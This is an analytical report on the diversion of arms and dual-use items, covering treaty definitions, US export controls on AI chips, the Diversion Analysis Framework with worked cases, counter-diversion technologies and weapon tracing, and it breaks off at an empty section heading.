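# Tracing the diversion of arms, dual-use technology and AI to unauthorised end users

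## What is diversion, and who counts as an unauthorised end user?

Diversion is the rerouting or appropriation of controlled goods for an unauthorised user or use, in violation of national or international law. In a typical case, the United Arab Emirates, which entered the war in Yemen in 2015 on the side of the Yemeni government, imported American-made armoured vehicles. American media later reported that some had reached the Giants Brigade, a pro-government militia that faces credible allegations of using child soldiers. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* describes the case as state-sponsored diversion, because the government that bought the vehicles passed them on to fighters who were not accountable to the original exporter.

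Governments control exports of weapons and of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Since October 2022, the United States has applied dual-use controls to the chips that train and run advanced AI models. When a government approves a sale of any of these items, it approves a particular recipient, and often a particular purpose, but it has limited means of knowing what happens to the item afterwards. Most of the terms for describing diversion to other users or purposes come from the arms trade.

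### A term the treaty leaves undefined

The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) in April 2013. The treaty obliges its members to prevent diversion but does not define the word, and neither do the other multilateral treaties on conventional arms. Wood (2020), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, the first issue brief in a series from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and three partner organisations, pieced together a working description from the treaty's other provisions, related agreements, dictionaries and even the literature on prescription drugs. It has three core elements:

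- an act, which is the rerouting or the appropriation of arms or related items;
- a breach of relevant national or international law;
- a potential change in who effectively controls or owns the items.

Diversion can happen at any point in the chain, from export and transit to storage and later resale. The exchange can take any form, including a gift, a lease or barter.

The second element matters because rerouting can be legal. If officials learn while a ship is at sea that the buyer is involved in crime, they may order the cargo elsewhere, which is diversion in the dictionary sense. The UN's 1996 guidelines on arms transfers use the phrase "unauthorized diversion", from which Wood infers that an authorised kind exists and that the treaty is not concerned with it. The third element includes the word "potential", so on a natural reading, a shipment that customs officers stop on its way to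 the wrong buyer still counts.

Wood deliberately tied the description to law and not simply to permission. Article 6 of the ATT forbids a transfer that breaks a UN arms embargo, or one that the state knows will supply a genocide, even if the state has signed every document for it. US practice is narrower. In 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, described unlawful diversion as the direction of an item "toward an unauthorized end-user for an unauthorized end-use". Read literally, that requires both the wrong user and the wrong use. The preamble to the ATT lists the two separately, alongside diversion to the illicit market.

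Under Article 11, every state party involved in a transfer of arms "shall take measures to prevent their diversion". The exporting state must assess the risk beforehand and consider ways to reduce it, including refusing the export. Exporting, importing and transit states must cooperate and exchange information where their laws allow and where it is feasible. A state that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", which may include alerting other affected states, examining the shipment and opening an investigation. The last two paragraphs only encourage states to share information about smuggling routes, corrupt officials and illicit brokers, and to report on what they have done.

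Article 11 covers only eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms. It omits ammunition and components, which other articles of the treaty address. Project Ploughshares points to a weakness in Article 7, which merely encourages a state to reconsider an export it has already authorised when new information appears, even if much of a multi-year order has yet to ship. Commercial computer chips do not fall into any of the eight categories, so the treaty's duties do not apply when people extend the concept of diversion to chips.

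### The wrong user and the wrong use

Discussion of diversion tends to focus on items reaching the wrong end user, meaning the person or body that finally holds them. Project Ploughshares argues that the treaty gives at least equal weight to items being put to the wrong use. The organisation describes two scenarios in which the end user stays the same but the end use changes. In one, a government buys arms for domestic security and uses them to fight a foreign war. In the other, it buys arms exclusively for training and then uses them in security operations.

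These scenarios do not quite fit the description in the UNIDIR brief, because nobody new gains control of the weapons. Wood's text explicitly mentions unauthorised end use a few lines later, so the mismatch is probably a drafting problem. It still matters in practice, because an inspector who finds the right number of rifles in the right armoury has ruled out a wrong user but learned very little about how the rifles are used. The problem is worse for a computer chip, which can switch from one customer's work to another's without leaving its rack.

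*Preventing Diversion* (Marsh, 2019) offers a shorter definition that covers both cases: a movement "from authorized to unauthorized possession or use". Marsh reads the treaty as covering diversion both during a transfer and after it is complete. A working group of the treaty's member states has taken the same view, which widens the exporter's task a good deal. Because weapons last for decades, an exporting state that takes post-delivery diversion seriously has to assess, before it ships anything, whether the recipient's institutions will be able to guard the stock for years to come.

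Marsh also argues that a diversion can occur if any one of the states involved in a transfer has not given its authorisation. The ATT counts export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering as parts of a transfer, and a different state may have authority over each. One of the article's examples is an export of small arms and ammunition from China to Nigeria that a broker arranged from the United Kingdom. British authorisation can matter in such a deal even if the goods never enter the United Kingdom.

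"Unauthorised" therefore describes an end user's position under particular rules, not its character. An unauthorised end user can be a militia, but it can also be an ordinary company, with a website and audited accounts, that lacks a permission one government requires. Most of the buyers who matter for AI chips are companies of the second kind.

### How export control works

Export controls start with a control list, which gives technical descriptions of the items that need permission to leave a country. Four informal groups of supplier states agree the main lists. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes them in a June 2026 backgrounder: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975; the Australia Group, for chemical and biological items, in 1985; the Missile Technology Control Regime, in 1987; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and related dual-use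 items, in 1996. The groups decide by consensus, and Russia, which belongs to three of them, has been blocking new entries. As a result, some recent controls on semiconductors exist only as national or EU rules.

To export a listed item, the exporter applies for a licence. The licensing authority considers the item, the destination, the recipient and the stated purpose, then grants the licence, grants it with conditions, or refuses it. Authorities also publish how they are inclined to decide. They may apply a "presumption of denial", which means an applicant can expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", which leaves the outcome open.

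No list can cover every dangerous sale, so governments add catch-all controls, which require a licence because of who will use an item or what for. These controls usually depend on what the exporter knew. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that US rules define "knowledge" to include "an awareness of a high probability". A seller who ignores obvious warning signs can therefore be liable even if nobody told them the truth. The law firm adds that in recent enforcement cases, a buyer's written assurance has not been enough to outweigh such signs.

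That written assurance is often an end-user certificate, in which the recipient states who will use the item and for what, commonly with a promise not to pass it on. The UN's 1996 guidelines recommended verifiable certificates as a defence against diversion. Certificates are only as reliable as the checks behind them, and states do not agree on the terms they contain. Wood cites an analysis in which Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, examined a sample of certificates and found certification practices "deeply inconsistent".

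Export controls can still apply after an item reaches its first foreign destination. A re-export is a shipment from the first country that received the item to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a foreign country. US regulations can require a licence for either, and also for some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A server lawfully exported from California to a distributor in Singapore may need a new US licence before it is shipped to Shanghai, and another before its owner there sells it to someone else in the city.

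### Theft, sanctions evasion and regret

Theft is the hardest related concept to separate from diversion. The UN Firearms Protocol of 2001 refers to "theft, loss or diversion", which implies that the three are different. Wood considers that reading at odds with what happens in badly guarded depots, where organised theft is one way weapons leave lawful control, and suggests that "illicit appropriation" can cover both theft and loss. A wider definition of diversion that includes theft seems more useful here, because a missing rifle poses the same danger whether a raider took it or a quartermaster sold it. Diversion is still broader than theft, since it also includes cases in which the lawful owner hands the goods over willingly.

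Trafficking also overlaps with diversion. The Firearms Protocol defines it as moving firearms between states when one of those states has not authorised the movement or the firearms are not properly marked. A pistol made in a clandestine workshop can be trafficked, but it has not been diverted because it was never in authorised hands.

Sanctions evasion differs from diversion in its legal basis. SIPRI explains that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve non-proliferation and security aims, while trade sanctions target a particular state or end user to change its behaviour. A shipment of dual-use parts to a Russian arms factory through a third country may be both diversion and sanctions evasion. A sanctioned bank that hides a payment evades sanctions without diverting anything, while an army that uses rifles supplied for training against protesters may have diverted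 them even if its country is under no sanctions. SIPRI also observes that the distinction between export controls and sanctions is becoming less clear, as the United States has used export controls to win trade concessions from China, and China has used its own to retaliate against the United States and to punish Japan.

A sale that was lawful when it happened is not diversion, even if a government later regrets allowing it. The two are easy to confuse in the case of AI chips, because American rules have changed so often that whether a shipment counts as diversion can depend on its date.

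### US controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first of the current controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain equipment for making semiconductors. The stated aim, quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), was to restrict China's ability to "purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications". From then on, applications to sell chips above the performance threshold to China faced a presumption of denial.

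Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, went on selling the A800 and H800 to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls, and according to Caixin Global's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), these two models came under restriction as well. An H800 that reached a Chinese laboratory in the summer of 2023 was therefore an ordinary purchase, but sending the same chip by the same route a year later without a licence would have been a violation. Nvidia next designed the H20, a weaker chip, for the Chinese market.

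The 2023 changes also required exporters, from 17 November, to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In most of the world, this applied whatever the buyer's own address, so an exporter needed a licence to supply a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence, because H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer through direct sale or diversion. It said the requirement would last indefinitely, but relented after about three months. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's explanation that Washington had been using the control as a bargaining tool in trade talks with Beijing. The licence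 requirement remained. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Nvidia said the government had assured it "that licenses will be granted", while a White House official insisted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Still Planning to Deny China Highest-End Chip Tech* (2025) that BIS would weigh each application. Within a year, the H20 went from needing no licence to needing one that was unlikely to be granted, and then to needing one that Nvidia expected to receive, although neither the chip nor its buyers had changed. Bessent's account also casts some doubt on the stated diversion risk, though a control can both serve as a bargaining tool and address a real risk.

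A rule extending restrictions on blacklisted firms to their affiliates was in effect for even less time. BIS published it on 30 September 2025, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective on 15 January, eased export controls by moving the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exports must still meet conditions on supply, testing and customer screening. The change applies only to exports directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports of these chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Shipping an H200 from Singapore to a Beijing data centre without a licence is therefore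 unlawful, even though the data centre could lawfully receive one from California under a licence.

The January rule keeps the presumption of denial for in-country transfers as well, and these make the question of whose law counts especially pressing. Suppose a Chinese company receives H200s under a licence and resells them to another company in the same city. Without a further American licence, the resale breaks US regulations, but it can still be legal in China, because those regulations are not part of Chinese law and the chips have not left the country. The resale is diversion by the test in the UNIDIR brief, because it is contrary to the national law of one relevant state. Under Marsh's test, the answer depends on whether the United States counts as a state "involved" in a sale between two Chinese firms. The US government holds that it does for as long as the chips remain subject to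 US regulations. The Chinese government has no obvious reason to agree, or to help an American investigator find the second buyer.

The Chinese government's views on who should buy these chips have little to do with diversion. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites reports that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told domestic companies not to buy them unless necessary.

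BIS's own changes made it unclear whether the corporate-nationality rule of 2023 still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved the rule, for the most advanced chips, into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that scheme. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that exporters still needed a licence to supply companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever the companies were. Data centre operators acting in good faith could keep using the chips they held "until further notice".

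A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the bureau was only clarifying requirements in place since 2023, but critics saw it as closing a loophole. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relayed the argument that non-enforcement had let such subsidiaries buy freely, and a claim that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips had gone this way. The text of the guidance supports the bureau on the law, since the requirement predates the Diffusion Rule, but it also shows how an exporter could have believed otherwise. The move matters a great deal to exporters because it changed the standard of fault. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that the 2023 version applied only when the seller had "knowledge" of the buyer's ownership, whereas the current version imposes strict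 liability. Even on the bureau's reading, these sales are an odd sort of diversion, because if the chips went to the customer on the invoice and stayed there, the fault was the missing licence rather than any rerouting.

The most recent change took effect on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A locally owned data centre in Kuala Lumpur could take delivery on 18 November with no licence requirement being enforced, but an order shipped a week later needed a licence.

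The same rule also covers chips that have already been delivered. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or the other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in the US rules. That equals roughly 570 chips at the January policy's ceiling of 21,000 units each. The requirement also applies when an operator bought its chips for a permitted purpose and only later began renting them to such customers, even if the chips have not moved or changed owner.

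BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's statements about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal "contestable". Operators that were providing computing power on this scale before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from its effective date, to obtain the licence they need to continue.

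## How does the Diversion Analysis Framework take a case apart?

The Diversion Analysis Framework (DAF) breaks cases of diversion into standard parts so that officials can compare cases and see which controls failed. UNIDIR, Conflict Armament Research and the Stimson Center, an American research institute, published it in 2021 as the third issue brief in their series on the Arms Trade Treaty. *Diversion Analysis Framework*, by Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues, presents it as a tool for conventional arms, ammunition and components, but adds that governments can use it for anything on their national control lists.

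### The four elements

The framework divides a case into four parts: the factors that made diversion easier, the point at which the items left authorised control, the method used at that point, and the actors involved.

Enabling factors fall into four groups. Deception includes forged or misused documents, front companies (firms that hide the real buyer), illicit brokers, and physical changes such as grinding off a serial number. Institutional weakness and failure includes state collapse, widespread corruption, poorly regulated finance, and governments that knowingly pass arms on. Illicit trafficking is a factor because a black market across the border gives people a reason to divert weapons. The last group, technologies, consists of 3D printing, modular weapons that buyers can assemble from parts bought separately, and the internet.

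The framework distinguishes factors, which can contribute to diversion at any stage of an item's life, from methods, which are acts at a particular stage. A forged certificate is a factor because it can help a diverter at the factory, the port or the depot, while unloading crates at the wrong port is a method. The framework has 25 methods across six points of diversion.

| Point of diversion | What it covers | Examples of methods |
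|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Items leave the factory or its on-site store | Theft by outsiders; secret overproduction by the manufacturer |
| Transfer | Items disappear between dispatch and receipt by the authorised end user | Rerouting by aircraft; rerouting by ship |
| Stockpiles | Items leave state or private storage, including stores of surplus and police evidence | Removal by staff; rental to an unauthorised user |
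| Active use and deployment | Items leave the hands of soldiers, police or other users outside secure storage | Capture in battle; desertion with a weapon |
| Non-regularisation and gaps in national controls | An event leaves the holder without authorisation | A family keeps a dead relative's gun; an owner does not reapply after the law changes |
| Unauthorised cross-border movement | Items are lawful in the country they leave but not in the one they enter | "Ant trade" in many small consignments; parts sent by post |

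Cross-border smuggling can be either the point of diversion or an enabling factor. If a rifle's lawful owner takes it into a country where possession is illegal, the border crossing is the point of diversion. If a thief first stole the rifle from a depot, the depot is the point of diversion, and the later crossing is trafficking, an enabling factor.

The actors are governments, private parties and non-state armed groups. Government actors include soldiers, licensing officers and state-owned arms factories. Private actors include brokers, shipping companies and individual gun owners. The armed groups range from street gangs to national liberation movements.

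### Where the categories came from

Malaret Baldo and colleagues derived these categories from more than 200 cases in over 120 documents. Their sources included reports by UN panels that monitor arms embargoes, national reports on small arms, research organisations' publications, news stories and experts' social media posts. They describe the documents as public, although their list also mentions confidential briefs. They first sorted the cases by point of diversion and actor, then went through them again to identify factors and methods.

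Most of the cases came from accounts originally written in English, because the researchers were limited by the languages they could read. They left out national reports in Arabic, Russian and Mandarin, which is a substantial gap because Russia and China are major arms exporters. The researchers also did not corroborate the accounts independently and "cast no judgement on the accuracy of such reports".

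The Diversion Analysis Framework builds on Conflict Armament Research's *Diversion Digest* series and the United Nations' *Diversion typology* (2020), a paper written on behalf of the chair of an expert group on surplus ammunition. The typology divides the life of ammunition into five stages and lists twelve "incident points" that can occur in them. Four of these (capture, fraud, state collapse and "unclear") apply to all five stages, so assigning a case to one of them does not narrow down the stage at which the diversion happened.

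The DAF largely fixes this by treating fraud and state collapse as enabling factors, and capture as a method at particular points. However, none of its six points matches the UN paper's "unclear" category. That category covered cases in which diversion is certain but its cause is not, such as when ammunition with a national army's import marks turns up with someone else. Without that option, a coder has to guess or leave a blank, and readers of the resulting table can't tell a guess from a finding.

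### The *Otterloo* shipment

Malaret Baldo and colleagues first work through the case of the *Otterloo*, a ship that carried 3,000 Kalashnikov-pattern rifles and 2.5 million rounds of ammunition from Nicaragua to Colombia, where the Autodefensas Unidas de Colombia (AUC), a paramilitary group, received them. Their brief dates the diversion to 1999, but the title of a UN case record it cites gives October 2001.

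Two arms dealers told the Nicaraguan government that they were brokers for the Panamanian National Police, and supported this with a fake purchase order and a fake end-user certificate. Nicaraguan officials did not verify that the police were the real buyer, although an inter-American convention on arms trafficking required them to. The captain of the *Otterloo* then gave the Nicaraguan and Mexican authorities bills of lading (documents that describe a cargo and its destination) that named Panama. The ship sailed to the Colombian port of Turbo without stopping in Panama, and unloaded at Turbo, where several customs agents were probably accomplices.

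In the framework's terms, the case breaks down as follows:

- **Enabling factors:** deception, through false documents, front companies and illicit brokering; institutional weakness, in Nicaragua's failure to verify the buyer; and illicit trafficking.
- **Point of diversion:** during transfer.
- **Method:** rerouting by ship.
- **Actors:** arms dealers, brokers, customs officers, other national authorities, shipping companies and the AUC.

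The best chance to stop the diversion came before the ship was loaded. A call from Managua to the Panamanian police, using a number that didn't come from the dealers' papers, would very likely have exposed the order as false. Later checks had less chance of working. Catching the ship at sea would have required someone to compare its course with the bill of lading and notice that it had not called at Panama. An inspection at Turbo would have depended on officials who were probably part of the scheme. Asking Panama to confirm delivery would have revealed the diversion, but only after the AUC had the rifles.

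So the point of diversion was on the voyage, but the decisive failure was in a government office. An analyst who recorded only the point and the method might recommend naval patrols or more port inspections. Recording the enabling factors as well shows much more clearly that the remedy was to verify the end user. Malaret Baldo and colleagues similarly conclude that the rerouting took place only after earlier controls had failed.

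### Two cases that call for other remedies

Verifying the buyer would have done little to stop Boko Haram, the jihadist group, from acquiring weapons around Lake Chad. In 2015 and 2016 Niger's army seized weapons and ammunition from the group's members, and researchers documented a sample of 10 weapons systems and more than 100 rounds. The most recent cartridges came from Algeria, China and Nigeria. China had originally sold some of the ammunition to Niger's authorities, and a state-owned factory had made the Nigerian cartridges for Nigeria's armed forces.

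Boko Haram obtained most of its supplies by attacking security positions, and some from corrupt officers. In 2013 a senior security officer in Niger's Diffa region stole newly acquired Chinese assault rifles, chiselled off the serial numbers and sold them. He had recruited three officers from other forces, who supplied him with rifles and ammunition for a promised share of the profits. The authorities prosecuted the officers.

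Malaret Baldo and colleagues code the case under two points, stockpiles and active use, and list violent capture and unauthorised sale among the methods. The *Otterloo* diversion depended on one false transaction, whereas these losses came from many small failures after lawful deliveries. The relevant controls are guarded depots, regular inventories and records of which officer holds which rifle. An exporter's licensing office could have helped only by judging beforehand whether the recipient could protect its stores.

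In the third worked case, an aircraft delivered 68 tons of weapons, including surface-to-air missiles, from Ukraine to Burkina Faso in March 1999. Burkina Faso's defence ministry had itself issued the end-user certificate, which stated that the weapons were for its sole use. According to a UN panel of experts, most of them went on within days to Liberia, which was under a UN arms embargo. If Ukrainian officials had called the ministry to verify the certificate, the ministry would presumably have confirmed it. To prevent the diversion, Ukraine would have had to doubt the ministry's word before the sale. A prompt inspection after delivery might at least have exposed the diversion.

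The important difference between the *Otterloo* and Burkina Faso cases is whether the named end user was a victim of the deception or a participant in it. An analyst who records only that a broker used a certificate to send arms to the wrong country would miss this difference. The framework captures it reasonably well because it has a separate factor for government-sponsored transfers.

### From coded cases to countermeasures

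Malaret Baldo and colleagues intend the framework mainly for collections of cases. A government would code every documented case from one setting, count how often each factor, point, method and actor appears, and direct its efforts at those that recur. If most cases involve staff taking weapons from depots, for instance, the government should probably fund better inventories before stricter export licensing. Users have to match remedies to patterns themselves, because the brief contains lessons from its three examples but no general table of remedies.

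Malaret Baldo and colleagues write that the framework does not explore the "dimension, scale, frequency, or number of diverted arms", yet they also suggest choosing countermeasures "based on the frequency" of the elements in coded cases. The two statements are compatible because the brief publishes no frequencies and leaves users to produce them. These frequencies are easy to misread because they count cases rather than weapons. If a ministry codes fifteen depot thefts of two rifles each and one diverted shipment of 3,000 rifles, depot theft makes up 94% of its cases but only about 1% of its missing rifles.

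Counts also depend on where people look. A depot that takes inventory every year will record a missing rifle, but a government that never asks recipients to confirm delivery will learn of few diversions in transit. The framework's categories are limited in the same way. They come from "detected and well-documented cases", so a method that nobody has caught yet has no code. A low count is therefore poor evidence that a stage is secure, although a high count is good evidence of a weakness.

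### Where coders can disagree

The categories overlap by design. Malaret Baldo and colleagues say they "should not be understood as mutually exclusive", since most incidents combine several. Shell companies, for example, appear both as a form of deception and as a type of actor. This overlap causes no problem when describing one case, but it complicates counting across cases because a single incident can add to several totals.

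They also accept that other researchers may reach "differing yet also valid" classifications from the same information. They report applying their definitions consistently, but no test of how often two coders agree. Their own examples suggest that agreement could be fairly low:

- They code the Burkina Faso case both as diversion during transfer and as unauthorised cross-border movement, but the *Otterloo* case only as diversion during transfer. Yet the *Otterloo* also carried a large consignment illegally across borders, which is one of the listed methods of cross-border movement.
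- The summary of the Burkina Faso case lists rerouting by ground transport, although the narrative describes no road journey. The narrative is tagged with "drop-off points", a method missing from the summary.
- The summary of the Boko Haram case lists a state-owned manufacturer as an actor. By the framework's definition, actors help to plan or carry out a diversion, but the account shows only that the factory made some of the cartridges.

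None of these choices would mislead someone who read the full narrative, but in a table of 200 cases, similar choices could change a category's place in the ranking that is supposed to guide spending.

A more serious gap concerns unauthorised use by an authorised holder. Malaret Baldo and colleagues include unauthorised use in their description of diversion, but none of the 25 methods is simply a change of use by such a holder. The seven methods listed under active use all involve losing a weapon or passing it on. There is no obvious code for a case in which a government buys rifles for training and then uses them in security operations.

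Such cases are common enough in the trade in components that *Countering the diversion of the components of conventional weapons* (Cops, 2024) treats a change of end use after delivery as a main method of diversion. It cites an example from Conflict Armament Research, in which a European company exported electromagnetic brakes for medical vehicles and the brakes ended up in air-to-surface missiles in north-east Syria.

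The technologies factor has the opposite problem because it can include events that are not diversion. UNIDIR (2026) describes 3D printing as a new source of illicit small arms, but someone who illegally prints a pistol at home has not diverted anything. Malaret Baldo and colleagues' entry on 3D printing covers both this kind of illegal production and lawfully printed weapons and designs that later reach unauthorised users, so coders would need to distinguish the two. The UN typology avoids this problem by treating illicit manufacture as a separate source of supply.

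### Matching the diagnosis to a remedy

The second issue brief in the series, which Wood and Paul Holtom published in October 2020, starts instead from states' duties under the treaty to prevent, detect, address and eradicate diversion. It sorts their options into systemic and practical measures. Systemic measures are standing arrangements, such as a licensing law or a customs service with powers to investigate. Practical measures are specific actions before, during or after a particular transfer. They depend on systemic measures, since an official can hardly refuse a licence without a law that requires one.

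In the Burkina Faso case, Italian police later arrested the arms dealer whose aircraft had carried most of the weapons to Liberia, but a court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over his brokering abroad. Wood and Holtom note that national laws may not name diversion as a crime. Where they don't, prosecutors have to rely on offences such as smuggling, illegal acquisition or money laundering. The brief suggests that states could make knowing diversion a serious crime, with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

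The brief also proposes questions for licensing officers, which appear again in the Stimson Center's *Strengthening Shared Understanding on the Impact of the ATT*. They concern the importing state, the type of weapon, the end user and the other parties to the deal. One is whether the importing state borders a country in armed conflict. Panama borders Colombia, so an officer with this list would have had a reason to examine the *Otterloo* order more closely, even without suspecting the certificate.

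The second brief is therefore more useful to an official assessing a licence application, while the DAF is better for working out why past decisions went wrong. An agency could use both by coding its old cases with the DAF and then checking whether its licensing questions would have detected the diversion.

Project D-TECT, run by UNIDIR and the Flemish Peace Institute, tries to connect the diagnosis of diversion risks to one class of remedy, technologies. Its method, set out in *Technologies to counter the diversion of small arms and light weapons* (Grand-Clément and Cops, 2023), is to identify the diversion risks for a given item, look for technologies that address them, and then examine whether those technologies would work in the place concerned. Grand-Clément and Cops warn against choosing a technology merely because it is available.

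Researchers at the institute that helped create the Diversion Analysis Framework (DAF) consider it "very well suited as a starting point" for the first step, but say that users must add an analysis of the particular item and location. They also describe the framework as having five stages, ending with destruction. The DAF has six points, none of which is destruction, and it covers surplus awaiting destruction under stockpiles. If researchers at this institute summarise the framework differently, other users may well do so too.

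In its second phase, the project asked practitioners to rate 14 technologies:

- marks on the item itself, in the form of 2D codes, chemical encoding or DNA coding;
- short-range electronic tags, using radio-frequency identification (RFID) or near-field communication;
- equipment for following or monitoring goods, consisting of electronic seals, satellite and mobile tracking, sensors and internet-connected devices;
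- document authentication and distributed ledgers, which are shared records that are hard to alter;
- software for big data analysis, language processing and computer vision.

Respondents scored the likely benefit of each technology and the barriers to using it, then discussed the results in workshops. For weapon components, Cops reports that respondents favoured different technologies at each stage.

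| Stage | Greatest expected benefit | Lowest barriers | Highest barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before export | Document authentication, connected devices, distributed ledgers, big data analysis | 2D codes, document authentication, chemical encoding | Satellite and mobile tracking, electronic seals, distributed ledgers |
| Transfer | Document authentication, electronic seals, satellite and mobile tracking, RFID, big data analysis | Document authentication, 2D codes, RFID | DNA coding, chemical encoding, distributed ledgers |
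| After delivery | Chemical encoding, DNA coding, 2D codes, sensors, connected devices | Document authentication, connected devices, 2D codes | Language processing, computer vision, DNA coding |

Document authentication works well before export and during transfer, and would have suited the *Otterloo* case, where the certificate was fake. It would not have helped with the Burkina Faso certificate, which the ministry really had issued. It is also limited because, as Cops notes, many components fall below the thresholds for export control, so nobody has to produce an end-user certificate for them, although customs and shipping papers still exist. Investigators currently struggle to find the point of diversion because components are small, numerous and often lack unique markings. Marking them could help, though mostly after a diversion has happened.

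Grand-Clément (2024), in *Assessing technologies to counter the diversion of small arms and light weapons*, likewise found that the technologies were generally better suited to detecting or identifying diversion than to preventing it. Infrastructure and cost were the greatest obstacles.

The ratings are the opinions of participants the project chose for their knowledge of trade and arms control, not results from field trials. The comparison of all 14 technologies for components is based on 28 responses. Grand-Clément notes that most contributions came from the UN's Western European and Others group, and that participants varied in how well they understood each technology. Participants judged all 14 technologies potentially useful, so the differences between stages are more informative than the overall verdict. Grand-Clément does not recommend any particular technology, saying that the choice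 depends on the context.

### Use since 2021

Most of the visible use of the DAF comes from people and organisations close to it. UNIDIR is a partner in D-TECT. A May 2022 campaign paper from the International Action Network on Small Arms, IANSA (2022), cites the framework and was written by Brian Wood, a member of the DAF research team. The three organisations that published the DAF also released a Counter-Diversion Assessment Tool in 2022, which helps states examine their own controls.

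Examples of governments or UN panels coding their cases with the framework are harder to find. Malaret Baldo and colleagues proposed that states use it to standardise what they report to the Arms Trade Treaty's *Diversion Information Exchange Forum (DIEF)*, where member and signatory states discuss detected or suspected cases. The treaty's members reviewed the forum at their tenth conference, in 2024, and confirmed that its terms of reference were still suitable. Its exchanges are informal and voluntary, so states could be using the framework there with little public record of it.

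Governments have shown clearer interest in the technologies. In 2024 a conference reviewing the UN's programme of action on small arms created a technical expert group. UNIDIR lists technology to counter diversion among the four main issues in the group's mandate.

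## How is a recovered item traced back, and where does the trail end?

An investigator who finds a rifle in a militia's store can rarely ask the previous owner where it came from. The investigator therefore starts with the factory that made the rifle and follows the records of each sale or transfer until they run out, at the last holder known to have had it lawfully. The diversion happened after that holder received it.

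### From the weapon to its last lawful holder

Conflict Armament Research, one of the three organisations behind the Diversion Analysis Framework, places small teams with local security forces and peacekeepers. When those forces secure a weapons site, the team photographs the items and any packaging or shipping papers, and tries to recover ground-off markings. The circumstances of the find are also evidence. A photograph of a rifle in a militia's store shows who held it, which is much harder to prove once the rifle is on a police shelf with no record of its seizure.

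The team then identifies the weapon from its marks. Two factories can use the same serial number, so the investigator usually also needs the maker, model and calibre. An importing country's stamp is especially useful because it can take the investigator several steps down the chain at once. The marks can also be false. According to Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing*, about 2% of the weapons it traces are counterfeit, and the share is much higher in West Africa and Afghanistan. In one case the Turkish manufacturer Girsan confirmed that it had made one of two pistols bearing its name and that the other was an unlicensed copy, which Girsan's records can't help trace.

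The team then sends a trace request, a letter asking what the recipient knows about the item. It includes all the markings, photographs and background information the team has gathered, according to WTTL's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*. The Council of the European Union's *Project in support of a global reporting mechanism on illicit conventional arms* (2026) sets out the rest of the procedure. For export-controlled items, Conflict Armament Research first writes to the relevant government's mission to the United Nations in New York. For other goods, it writes to the manufacturer or exporter. It then waits 28 days, during which it may not publish anything about the item, and can send a reminder if nobody has answered.

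If the reply names the next buyer, the organisation sends that buyer a new request. A chain of four holders who each take 28 days to answer would take 16 weeks to follow. Each respondent also receives a draft summary of what it disclosed and has another 28 days to suggest corrections. Even so, in some cases field teams have discovered an unauthorised transfer within two months of the weapon leaving the factory.

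Police forces trace weapons they recover at home in a similar way. IANSA's *Marking and Tracing* (2021) recommends that they begin with a domestic trace, to establish whether the weapon became illicit inside the country or may have entered it illegally. If it seems to have come from abroad, an international trace follows. The aim of both is to find when and where the weapon became illicit, so that the authorities can prosecute whoever diverted it and prevent a repeat.

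Many traces do not get that far. Suppose a factory's records show that it sold a rifle to a defence ministry in 2009, and the ministry does not reply to the tracing request. The trail ends at the ministry, but the ministry may have lawfully sold the rifle to another country in 2014, and thieves may have taken it from a depot there. The last lawful holder in the available records may therefore not be the last lawful holder. In the DAF's terms, such a trace rules out some points of diversion without identifying the right one.

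### The International Tracing Instrument and iTrace

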